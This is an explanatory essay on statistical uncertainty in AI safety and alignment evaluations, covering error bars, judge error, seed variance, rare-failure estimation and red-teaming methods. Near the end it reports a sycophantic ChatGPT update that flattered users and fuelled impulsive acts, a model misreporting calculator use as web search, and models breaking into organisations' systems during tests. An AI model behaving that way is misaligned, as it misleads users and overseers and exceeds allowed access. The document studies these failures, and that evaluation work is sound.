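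Which errors count depends on what the gain is supposed to measure. If Ji and colleagues only wanted to know how often GPT-4 preferred Aligner's rewrites on their 700 prompts, they would have almost no uncertainty to report. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether this type of training makes models less harmful. For that question, the prompts, the judge and the training run are all samples of what the researchers could have used, so each adds uncertainty.

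Metrologists distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. JCGM defines repeatability conditions as the same procedure, operators, measuring system and location over a short period, and reproducibility conditions as different locations, operators and measuring systems. Running the same judge twice on the same answers tests repeatability. Testing reproducibility requires at least another judge, and preferably another laboratory.

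### The standard error of a net win rate

The choice of prompts is the easiest source of error to calculate. Score each comparison as +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The net win rate, d, is the average of these scores over n comparisons. The squared scores are 1 for wins and losses and 0 for ties, so they average (W + L) / n. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing it by n gives the variance of the mean. The standard error is the square root:

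SE = √( ((W + L) / n − d²) / n )

When Ji and colleagues compared a small corrected model with a larger uncorrected one on BeaverTails, the small model's answers were more helpful 354 times, equal 55 times and less helpful 290 times. So n = 699 and d = (354 − 290) / 699, or 9.2%. The variance is 0.921 − 0.008 = 0.913, and the standard error is √(0.913 / 699), or 3.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2% to 16%.

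The interval excludes zero, so this is reasonable evidence that the small model was more helpful on questions of this kind, but much weaker evidence of how large the gain was. On HarmfulQA, the net win rate was +5.1% with an interval from −2% to 12%, so the small model might not have been more helpful at all.

Ties reduce the standard error. The harmlessness result on BeaverTails (119 wins, 537 ties and 42 losses) has a similar net win rate of +11.0%, but a standard error of only 1.8 points and an interval of 8% to 14%. If a paper publishes only net win rates, readers cannot calculate either interval exactly.

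Adding prompts reduces measurement error slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. With few ties, an interval of ±2 points would require about 8,800 prompts.

The calculation treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population of questions, an assumption Miller (2024) states in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Nobody draws test prompts at random from everything users might ask, so the interval applies only to questions like those in the test set.

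In a large table of results, some confidence intervals will miss the true value by chance. Among the 33 helpfulness scores for Aligner on HarmfulQA, about one or two should have 95% intervals that miss for this reason alone. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) corrected for this when comparing nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, all between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and comparing the models' answers to individual questions might have separated more of them.

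### Shared prompts and related prompts

Those individual answers matter because two models often fail on the same questions. Suppose that on the same 700 risky prompts, model A gives 42 harmful answers (6%) and model B gives 28 (4%). Treating the two rates as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points for the difference and an interval from −0.3 to 4.3 points. But if both models failed on 21 of the same prompts, those failures cancel in the comparison, leaving 21 prompts where only A failed and 7 where only B did. The formula for the net win rate, with 21 and 7 as the wins and losses, gives a standard error of 0.75 points and an interval from 0.5 to 3.5. The paired analysis therefore detects a difference that the unpaired one misses on the same data.

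Miller recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. A net win rate is already paired, since the judge sees both answers to each prompt. When papers publish only separate harmful-response and over-refusal rates for each model, readers can usually calculate only the wider, unpaired confidence interval for the difference.

Related prompts increase the uncertainty in a score. A safety test may contain several paraphrases or translations of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten such prompts provide less information than ten unrelated ones. A clustered standard error accounts for how similar the scores are within each group. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the ordinary one. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in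 several languages, it was nearly twice as large.

If the 699 BeaverTails comparisons had been 233 requests, each worded three ways with the same verdict every time, the standard error of the net win rate would rise from 3.6 to 6.3 points. The interval around +9.2% would then run from −3% to 21%.

### When the judge makes mistakes

None of these intervals allow for wrong verdicts. Two rates describe how accurate a judge is at spotting harmful answers. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests such as disease screening:

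true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and flags 6% of a model's answers. The true harmful-response rate is then (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.75, or about 1.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 13 are harmful, and the judge correctly flags 11 of them. It also flags 49 of the 987 safe answers, so more than four fifths of its 60 flags are false alarms.

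This makes two fairly safe models hard to compare. If the judge flags 6% of one model's answers and 5.5% of another's, the models look almost equally safe. But the corrected rates are 1.3% and 0.7%, so the second model gives about half as many harmful answers. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 3,500 prompts per model with a perfect judge and about 34,000 with this one, because the false alarms add noise.

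The correction also depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 94% instead of 95%, the model with 6% of its answers flagged would have a true rate of zero, and at 96% the rate would be 2.6%. Estimating the specificity to within one point takes about 1,800 human-labeled safe answers. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty about the judge in their confidence interval. With 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels each for safe and harmful answers, the simple version of their formula gives the estimate of 1.3% a standard error of 2.3 points. About 80% of the variance of the estimate comes from the limited number of labels. They suggest dividing the labels unequally between the two types of answer, and here nearly all should go to safe answers.

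If a judge has the same error rates for both models, the difference between them looks smaller than it is. The observed difference is the true one multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.75 in this example. Random mistakes also shrink the gap when a judge compares answers directly. If the judge picks the wrong winner 10% of the time, whichever model wrote the better answer, a true net win rate of +20% appears as +16%. Random judge error is therefore a poor explanation for a large reported gain.

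Errors that favour one model are more serious. Suppose two models both have a true harmful-response rate of 1.3%, but one explains its refusals and the other refuses in a single sentence. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the explanations and 1% of the short refusals, the observed rates are 6.0% and 2.1%, and the model with short refusals appears almost three times as safe. An effect of this size is plausible, since Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a finding from *Safer or Luckier?* that an apology at the start of an answer can shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%.

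Even a small check on a judge can be useful. Kaplan tested a judge on published medical answers to 200 questions. It labelled every correct answer safe but flagged only 77% of the harmful ones. According to this judge, one of Kaplan's retrained models gave harmful advice on 54% of questions. Correcting for the harmful answers the judge misses raises that to about 70%. This assumes the judge detects harm equally well in the model's own answers, which may differ from the published ones.

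Human labels are not perfectly reliable either. Lee and colleagues treat them as the truth, but the workers who labeled data for *Safe RLHF* agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time. Correcting a judge model against one group's labels therefore estimates what that group would have said.

### Other judges and other instructions

Few papers use more than one or two judges, and most use a single set of instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much uncertainty this hides. In the method, called total evaluation error, several judges mark the same answers under several wordings of the instructions. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variation comes from the test items, the judges, the wordings and their combinations.

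Messing applied it to 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three judge models. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. The wording of the instructions had little effect by itself, but its interaction with the judge accounted for 12.4%. In this test and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

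Adding prompts doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge. Suppose net win rates vary across judges with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 700 prompts and few ties, the prompts contribute a standard error of 3.6 points, so the total standard error is √(3.6² + 3²), or 4.7 points. With 70,000 prompts, the prompts contribute only 0.36 points, but the total is still 3.0. An ordinary confidence interval, which accounts only for the sampling of prompts, would then be about eight times too narrow.

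In Messing's analysis of Chatbot Arena data, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording performed reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it at least 95% of the time. On AILuminate, using three judges and three wordings would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. The largest design Messing considered would cost 120 times as much and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

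Kaplan seems to contradict this because it measured something different. It attributes only 2 to 16% of the noise to the judge and most of the rest to the tested models' own randomness. Kaplan had one judge mark the same answers twice, which tests repeatability, and the labels matched 98.5% of the time. Messing had different judges mark the same answers, which tests reproducibility, and they often disagreed.

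Messing's ratios probably overstate the problem for some comparisons. A stricter judge raises the harmful-response rates of both models, so much of its effect cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. A judge's preference for long or cautious answers doesn't cancel in this way. The corrected intervals also allow for judges outside the panel, so they are too wide for a reader who only cares about the three judges on it.

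### One training run

Training also involves chance. Researchers set a random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the training examples, and a different seed produces a slightly different model. Whether this variation matters depends on what is being measured. Longjohn and colleagues leave it out of their intervals because they want to evaluate finished models, not the methods that produced them. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a particular model. But a paper on a new alignment method makes a claim about the method, and one training run provides only one sample of the models that method can produce.

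In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated the same training recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. They had been reporting differences "finer than our ruler could resolve". They studied reasoning in a less common language, so the ratio may not hold for alignment.

Alignment researchers still rarely repeat training, mainly because retraining costs far more than retesting. Most results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for example, come from a single model. For *SHARD* (2026), a method for making models both helpful and harmless, the researchers could not afford to retrain every model, so they generated new answers from the same trained models five times. Win rates moved by a few points and harmlessness barely moved, but as they acknowledge, this doesn't show how much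 the results would change with a new training run.

Where researchers have repeated the training, large safety gains have mostly held up:

- The researchers behind *DACE* (2026) trained their method and a rival three times each on one model. The main differences in safety were 10 to 100 times as large as the variation between seeds. The order of the two methods on harmless requests and instruction following was noise.
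- For *HARC* (2026), the researchers trained their own method with three seeds and reached the same conclusions. They trained the rival methods only once, so the variation in those scores is unknown.
- *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports rates from one training run per setting. In a check with five runs, the spread was small compared with the gaps of 30 to 60 points that the paper mostly discusses.
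- Kaplan's model trained entirely on harmful advice gave 12.1 points fewer acceptable answers with one seed and 12.4 points fewer with another.

With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. Even so, a difference of ten standard deviations between two methods with three runs each is far too large to be due to chance.

Single runs also make it hard to explain the 28-point drop in Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness score between the smallest Aligner and the mid-sized one. The two Aligners were trained separately, and without a second training run at each size, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to size.

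Developers add another error when they train several versions and publish the one that scores highest. If five versions are equally good and their scores have independent standard errors of 3.6 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. Testing the chosen version again on new prompts would remove this bias.

### How common are error bars?

There seems to be no published count of how many alignment papers report error bars, and the closest evidence concerns benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the share of answers that pass or fail, and that benchmarks typically report this share without a confidence interval. Messing surveyed ten well-known benchmarks, and none separated the effects of wording, randomness in the answers and their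 interactions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods of AI risk assessment generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

Published error bars can also be too narrow. Some cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions, as the check for *SHARD* did. OpenAI warned in its GPT-5 system card that resampling answers to fixed problems "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". An error bar is hard to interpret unless the paper explains which sources of error the bar includes.

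Missing error bars matter most when researchers report no change. After harmless fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests that one of Kaplan's models refused fell from 87% to 79%. That could be a real loss of safety, but with only 35 requests it could also be due to chance. A test of that size can reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. Kaplan therefore reports how large a change the test could have missed, which is more useful than saying that the difference was not significant.

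### How large must a gain be?

A natural reply is that none of this threatens a really large gain. The table gives a rough idea of what "large" means for a net win rate on 700 prompts with few ties. It borrows Messing's ratios for the judge and wording, and assumes that the standard deviation between training runs is twice the standard error from the prompts:

| Sources of error included | Standard error | Smallest gain whose 95% interval excludes zero |
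|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 3.6 points | 7% |
| Prompts and training run | 8.1 points | 16% |
| Prompts, judge and wording | 7.7 to 12.0 points | 15% to 24% |
| All of these | 10.6 to 14.0 points | 21% to 28% |

These estimates are cautious because both ratios come from other tasks, and results have often varied much less between safety training runs. The true gain would have to be even larger, around 30% to 39% if all the sources count, for there to be a good chance, before the test, of detecting it.

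By this standard, the +9.2% for helpfulness on BeaverTails is weak evidence that Aligner would help again with a new judge and a new training run. The +32.4% for harmlessness on HarmfulQA is much stronger evidence. Aligner-7B's average harmlessness gain of 23.8% is in the doubtful range, but a lucky training run probably doesn't explain it, because all three sizes of Aligner had positive harmlessness scores. GPT-4 judged all three, however, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias in the judge.

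The drop in harmful answers from 53.1% to 2.45% with *Safe RLHF* is also too large for any plausible judge error rates to explain. For example, if the judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the true rates would be about 66% and 0.6%.

A large gain is unlikely to be random error alone, but it can still come from a judge that rewards the wrong thing. For example, the fake model that gave the same answer to every AlpacaEval instruction would have had a confidence interval only a few points wide around its high score.

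## What can an average say about rare and severe failures?

Even with a reliable judge and a narrow confidence interval, an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and each one has a severity of 1 on some scale. Model B gives a harmful answer only 0.01% of the time, but with a severity of 100. Both models have the same average harm per answer:

A: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

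B: 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01

Over a million answers, A produces 10,000 minor failures and B produces 100 severe ones. B's failures are tail failures, meaning they are rare but severe.

An evaluator who gives each model 700 prompts, as Ji and colleagues did with their sets of risky questions, will almost certainly see A fail, usually about seven times. The chance of seeing B fail at least once is 1 − 0.9999^700, or about 7%. In the other 93% of tests, B's measured average harm is zero. If B fails once, its measured average is 100 / 700, or 0.14, which is about fourteen times the true value. The average would be accurate over millions of prompts, but a test of ordinary size makes B look either perfectly safe or far worse than it is.

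### The rule of three

A test without failures still sets a limit on how often a model fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

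| Prompts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million uses | Chance that the test would have caught B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.43% | 4,300 | 7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 95% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | Over 99.9% |

A perfect score on 700 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate 43 times as high as B's. This limit assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses a fifth of them, the limit rises to 0.54%.

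*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. Ruling out that rate by direct testing would take three billion prompts without a failure.

### Asking again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so someone who is refused can ask again and may get a different answer. If each answer has a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1%, this chance is about 1% after 10 tries, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000.

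Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this on five small open models that had all had safety training. They put 313 plainly harmful questions to each model, without any jailbreak. They recorded how many questions got a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next word, and how many got at least one in 10,000 random samples:

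| Model | Most likely answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these failures may be the judge's false alarms, which add up over 10,000 answers, but Olmo's low score suggests that false alarms were rare.

Since the number of tries changes the result so much, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that evaluators fix it in advance and report it with the score.

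The wording of a question can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 of the questions in 25 ordinary ways, and some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, rewording raised the chance from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses importance sampling to estimate such small probabilities. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from the altered version, and corrects for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates usually matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but the method requires access to the model's parameters.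 The paper warns that it also becomes unreliable if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original sometimes does. The 28% is much more certain than the estimate of 1 in 8 million, because 10,000 direct samples are too few to check a probability that small.

### Measures of the tail

Evaluators can also describe the worst answers separately. The common measures give very different pictures of models A and B:

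| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99.5th percentile of harm | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% of answers | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of answers | 1 | 10 |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 |
| Failures per million answers | 10,000 minor | 100 severe |

These are the true values, which an evaluator would have to estimate from a sample.

Evaluators usually look for a model's worst case by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail. A single bad answer is enough to report a worst case, but the worst answer they find depends on how hard they look, so the true worst case may be more severe. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teaming also doesn't show how often a failure would occur in ordinary use.

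**High quantiles.** The 99th percentile is the level of harm that only 1% of answers exceed. In a test with 700 answers, seven lie above it, and fewer than one lies above the 99.9th percentile. A quantile also doesn't reflect how severe the failures beyond it are. B's 99.5th percentile is zero and would still be zero if its failures were a hundred times as severe. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this criticism and recommends the expected loss beyond a quantile instead.

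**Expected loss beyond a quantile**, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average harm of the worst 1% of answers, or of some other fraction. It takes severity into account, but it needs a numerical severity score for each answer and a lot of data. Estimating it for the worst 1% by ordinary sampling means discarding 99 of every 100 answers, a problem that *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) raises for training. The result also depends on the fraction chosen. A and B tie on the worst 1% because that fraction contains all the harm either model does. B looks worse only when the fraction is smaller than 1%, and an evaluator who doesn't know how rare the failures are can't be sure of choosing a small enough one.

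An evaluator can sort failures by severity and report the number at each level. This requires clear definitions and a judge that can tell the levels apart, but nobody has to decide how many insults are as bad as one set of weapon instructions. The rule of three applies to each level separately, so a test with seven minor failures and no severe ones in 700 prompts is still consistent with a severe failure rate of up to 0.43%.

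Severity weighting multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results back into one number, so the weights can decide the ranking. Bai and colleagues rated harm from 0 to 4, and on such a scale the worst possible failure counts only four times as much as the mildest. If A's failures score 1 and B's score 4, the averages are 0.01 and 0.0004, and B looks 25 times safer than A.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

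Most tests record only whether each answer was harmful, so a thousand harmless answers don't show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 0.1% will probably look safe on one try, but it is much more worrying than one with a probability of 0.0001%.

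They forecast the riskiest prompt in a large deployment in four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in a test set, for example 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

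The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the Gumbel type, whose upper tail forms a straight line on these axes.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−4 and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10^−3. The size of the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the share of prompts falls tenfold. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold drop, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is therefore 10^−1.69, or about 2%, which is much higher than the probability for any prompt in the test.

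Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. Across four models, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

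The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error was calculated over the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been off by a factor of more than 2,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. But a developer with only one forecast can't tell whether it is off by that much.

To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, though a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities were also much higher, which leaves less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted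 whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same source, which won't be true when attackers adapt to a model. The line is also based on only ten prompts, so a different test set can give a different forecast. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests, and extending the line to billions of prompts assumes that the same pattern continues. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the method as best suited to anticipating when rare failures might appear at scale, and offers a different one for measuring the probability of a single rare event.

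Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their own estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions, they accurately predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. But they split the questions at random, so nearly every original question must have had rewordings in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new questions would be harder.

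### When the average and the upper quantiles disagree

Developers can also try to control rare, severe failures during training. Fine-tuning a model on a new task can weaken its safety training, and the usual defences limit the average damage over a set of safety examples. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that such a limit still allows serious damage to some of the examples. Suppose the average damage must stay below 0.01 and anything above 0.1 is unacceptable. Then 5% of the examples can have unacceptable damage if the rest have none. The limit does provide some protection, since at most 10% of the examples can exceed 0.1 if damage is never negative. In practice it can be negative, and improvements on easy examples can then hide even more damage.

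Entesari and Fazlyab instead use a chance constraint, which limits the share of safety examples with unacceptable damage:

share of examples with damage above τ ≤ α

They measure damage by how much less likely the model has become to give the desired safe answer, and set τ to 0.1 and α to 5%. They replace the count of violations with a sloping function that is never lower than the count, because the count changes in jumps, which ordinary training methods can't handle. At each step, they make the normal training update if it respects the limit, and otherwise make the smallest change to the update that brings it within the limit.

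They tested this on three open models. They first gave each model safety training, then fine-tuned it on an ordinary task with data that was half harmful examples. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer to 700 harmful prompts was harmful, and flagged answers above 0.4. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B, with sentiment classification as the task:

| Version of the model | Share flagged | Median probability | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
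|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 0.365 | 0.707 | 0.938 |
| After safety training | 35.0% | 0.296 | 0.738 | 0.961 |
| Then ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 0.446 | 0.890 | 0.992 |
| Then fine-tuning with the chance constraint | 34.0% | 0.272 | 0.726 | 0.947 |

The chance constraint kept every figure close to its value after safety training, while ordinary fine-tuning made all of them worse. The initial safety training lowered the share of flagged answers by 8 points and improved the median, but raised the 90th and 99th percentiles. Entesari and Fazlyab don't discuss this rise. It may be sampling noise, since the standard error of the 90th percentile is roughly 0.02 with 700 prompts.

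The flagged share and the 90th percentile disagree more clearly for a rival defence called Vaccine. When the task was sorting news articles, the larger Qwen-3.5-9B had 62.2% of its answers flagged with Vaccine and 67.2% without any defence, but the 90th percentile was 0.938 with Vaccine and 0.885 without it. The evidence that Vaccine made the upper tail worse is stronger than the evidence that it reduced the share of flagged answers, because over three training runs each, the difference in the 90th percentile is about five times its standard error, while the difference in the flagged share is only about twice its standard error.

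The chance constraint had a similar problem on this model. The flagged share stayed between 53.6% and 54.8% on all three tasks, compared with 54.6% after safety training, but the 90th percentile rose from 0.781 to between 0.822 and 0.857. The constraint applies to the model's probability of giving certain prepared safe answers, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the answers the model writes to new prompts.

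These quantiles also describe how confident the classifier is, not how severe a failure is. Because a third or more of the answers were flagged, the experiment mainly covers common failures, and a failure as rare as B's would probably not appear in it.

### Has the worst case improved?

By 2023, training on human feedback had clearly improved the average behaviour of language models, but its effect on their worst behaviour was uncertain. Angell and colleagues have since shown that safety-trained models can still have a small chance of answering many questions harmfully, and that this chance varies enormously with the wording. They didn't test the same models before safety training, so their results don't show how much the training reduced the worst risks. They also tested only small models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

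Researchers have also changed the training objective. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of human-feedback training that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of answers to each prompt. This can only reduce failures to which the reward model gives low scores.

Methods for measuring rare failures have also improved. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has a model begin many answers and regularly shifts computing effort to the beginnings that seem most likely to end in failure. Eshra and colleagues search for bad prompts in stages, each time keeping the worst prompts and generating variations that are at least as bad. If they keep the worst tenth at each stage, three stages reach failures with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as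 200 evaluations to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers. Those failures waste computing power but are easy to score automatically, unlike most kinds of harm.

### Situations missing from the test

The results of all these methods depend on the prompts. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially with how they generated prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as failure rates in real use. A million harmless answers to short questions would provide almost no evidence about what a model does halfway through a long task with access to a company's files.

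The most direct remedy is to test on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. A judge model then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over several releases, the predicted rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

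The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and less to changes in what users asked.

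Sample size still limits what real conversations can reveal. OpenAI can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Past conversations may also differ from what people will ask a more capable model to do. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming, which can create situations that no user has yet tried, though it doesn't measure how often they will arise.

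## Have good average scores missed serious misbehaviour in practice?

Developers decide to release models partly based on average scores, and occasionally they explain publicly what those scores missed. OpenAI did so in 2025 after withdrawing a ChatGPT update, and Anthropic did so in 2026 after finding that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but they contain details about release decisions that outsiders rarely learn.

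### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, noticed a problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

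OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some of the experts who try out each new model by hand said that this one "felt" slightly off, although they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no score to weigh against the good results. It trusted those results over the experts' vague unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

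Approval can rise while answers get worse. Suppose users are right in 80% of conversations and mistaken in the other 20%. An honest model and a flattering one give the same answers when the user is right, and users approve of 70% of them. When the user is mistaken, they approve of 40% of honest corrections but 80% of flattering agreements:

honest: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

flattering: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% = 72%

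The flattering model gains 8 points of approval, and every answer that differs is worse.

Training can turn this preference into a habit. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.1 lower than an honest one, and user feedback scores it 0.4 higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback has 10%, the flattering answer scores 0.05 lower overall, but at 70% and 30% it scores 0.05 higher. It scores higher whenever user feedback has more than 20% of the weight. Several small changes could therefore each look harmless but together make the flattering answer score higher, which is consistent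 with OpenAI's report that each change had seemed beneficial individually.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to win approval should do well on all of them. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy to its release tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

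### How the best-aligned model can be the riskiest

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, Anthropic rated it the best-aligned model the company had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic model. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

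Anthropic says that a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and that it often solves problems in ways an ordinary user finds hard to follow. Anthropic also says that people give such a model more freedom and watch it less closely because it is usually reliable.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separates the chance that a model will attempt something harmful from the chance that the attempt will succeed. Alignment scores mostly concern the attempts. A rough formula for the total is:

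expected harm = number of tasks × rate of misbehaviour × harm per incident

Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10 of every million tasks and a new one in only 2. If people give the new model three times as many tasks and each incident does five times as much harm, the expected harm triples from 10 units to 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, even though the rate of misbehaviour is five times lower. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

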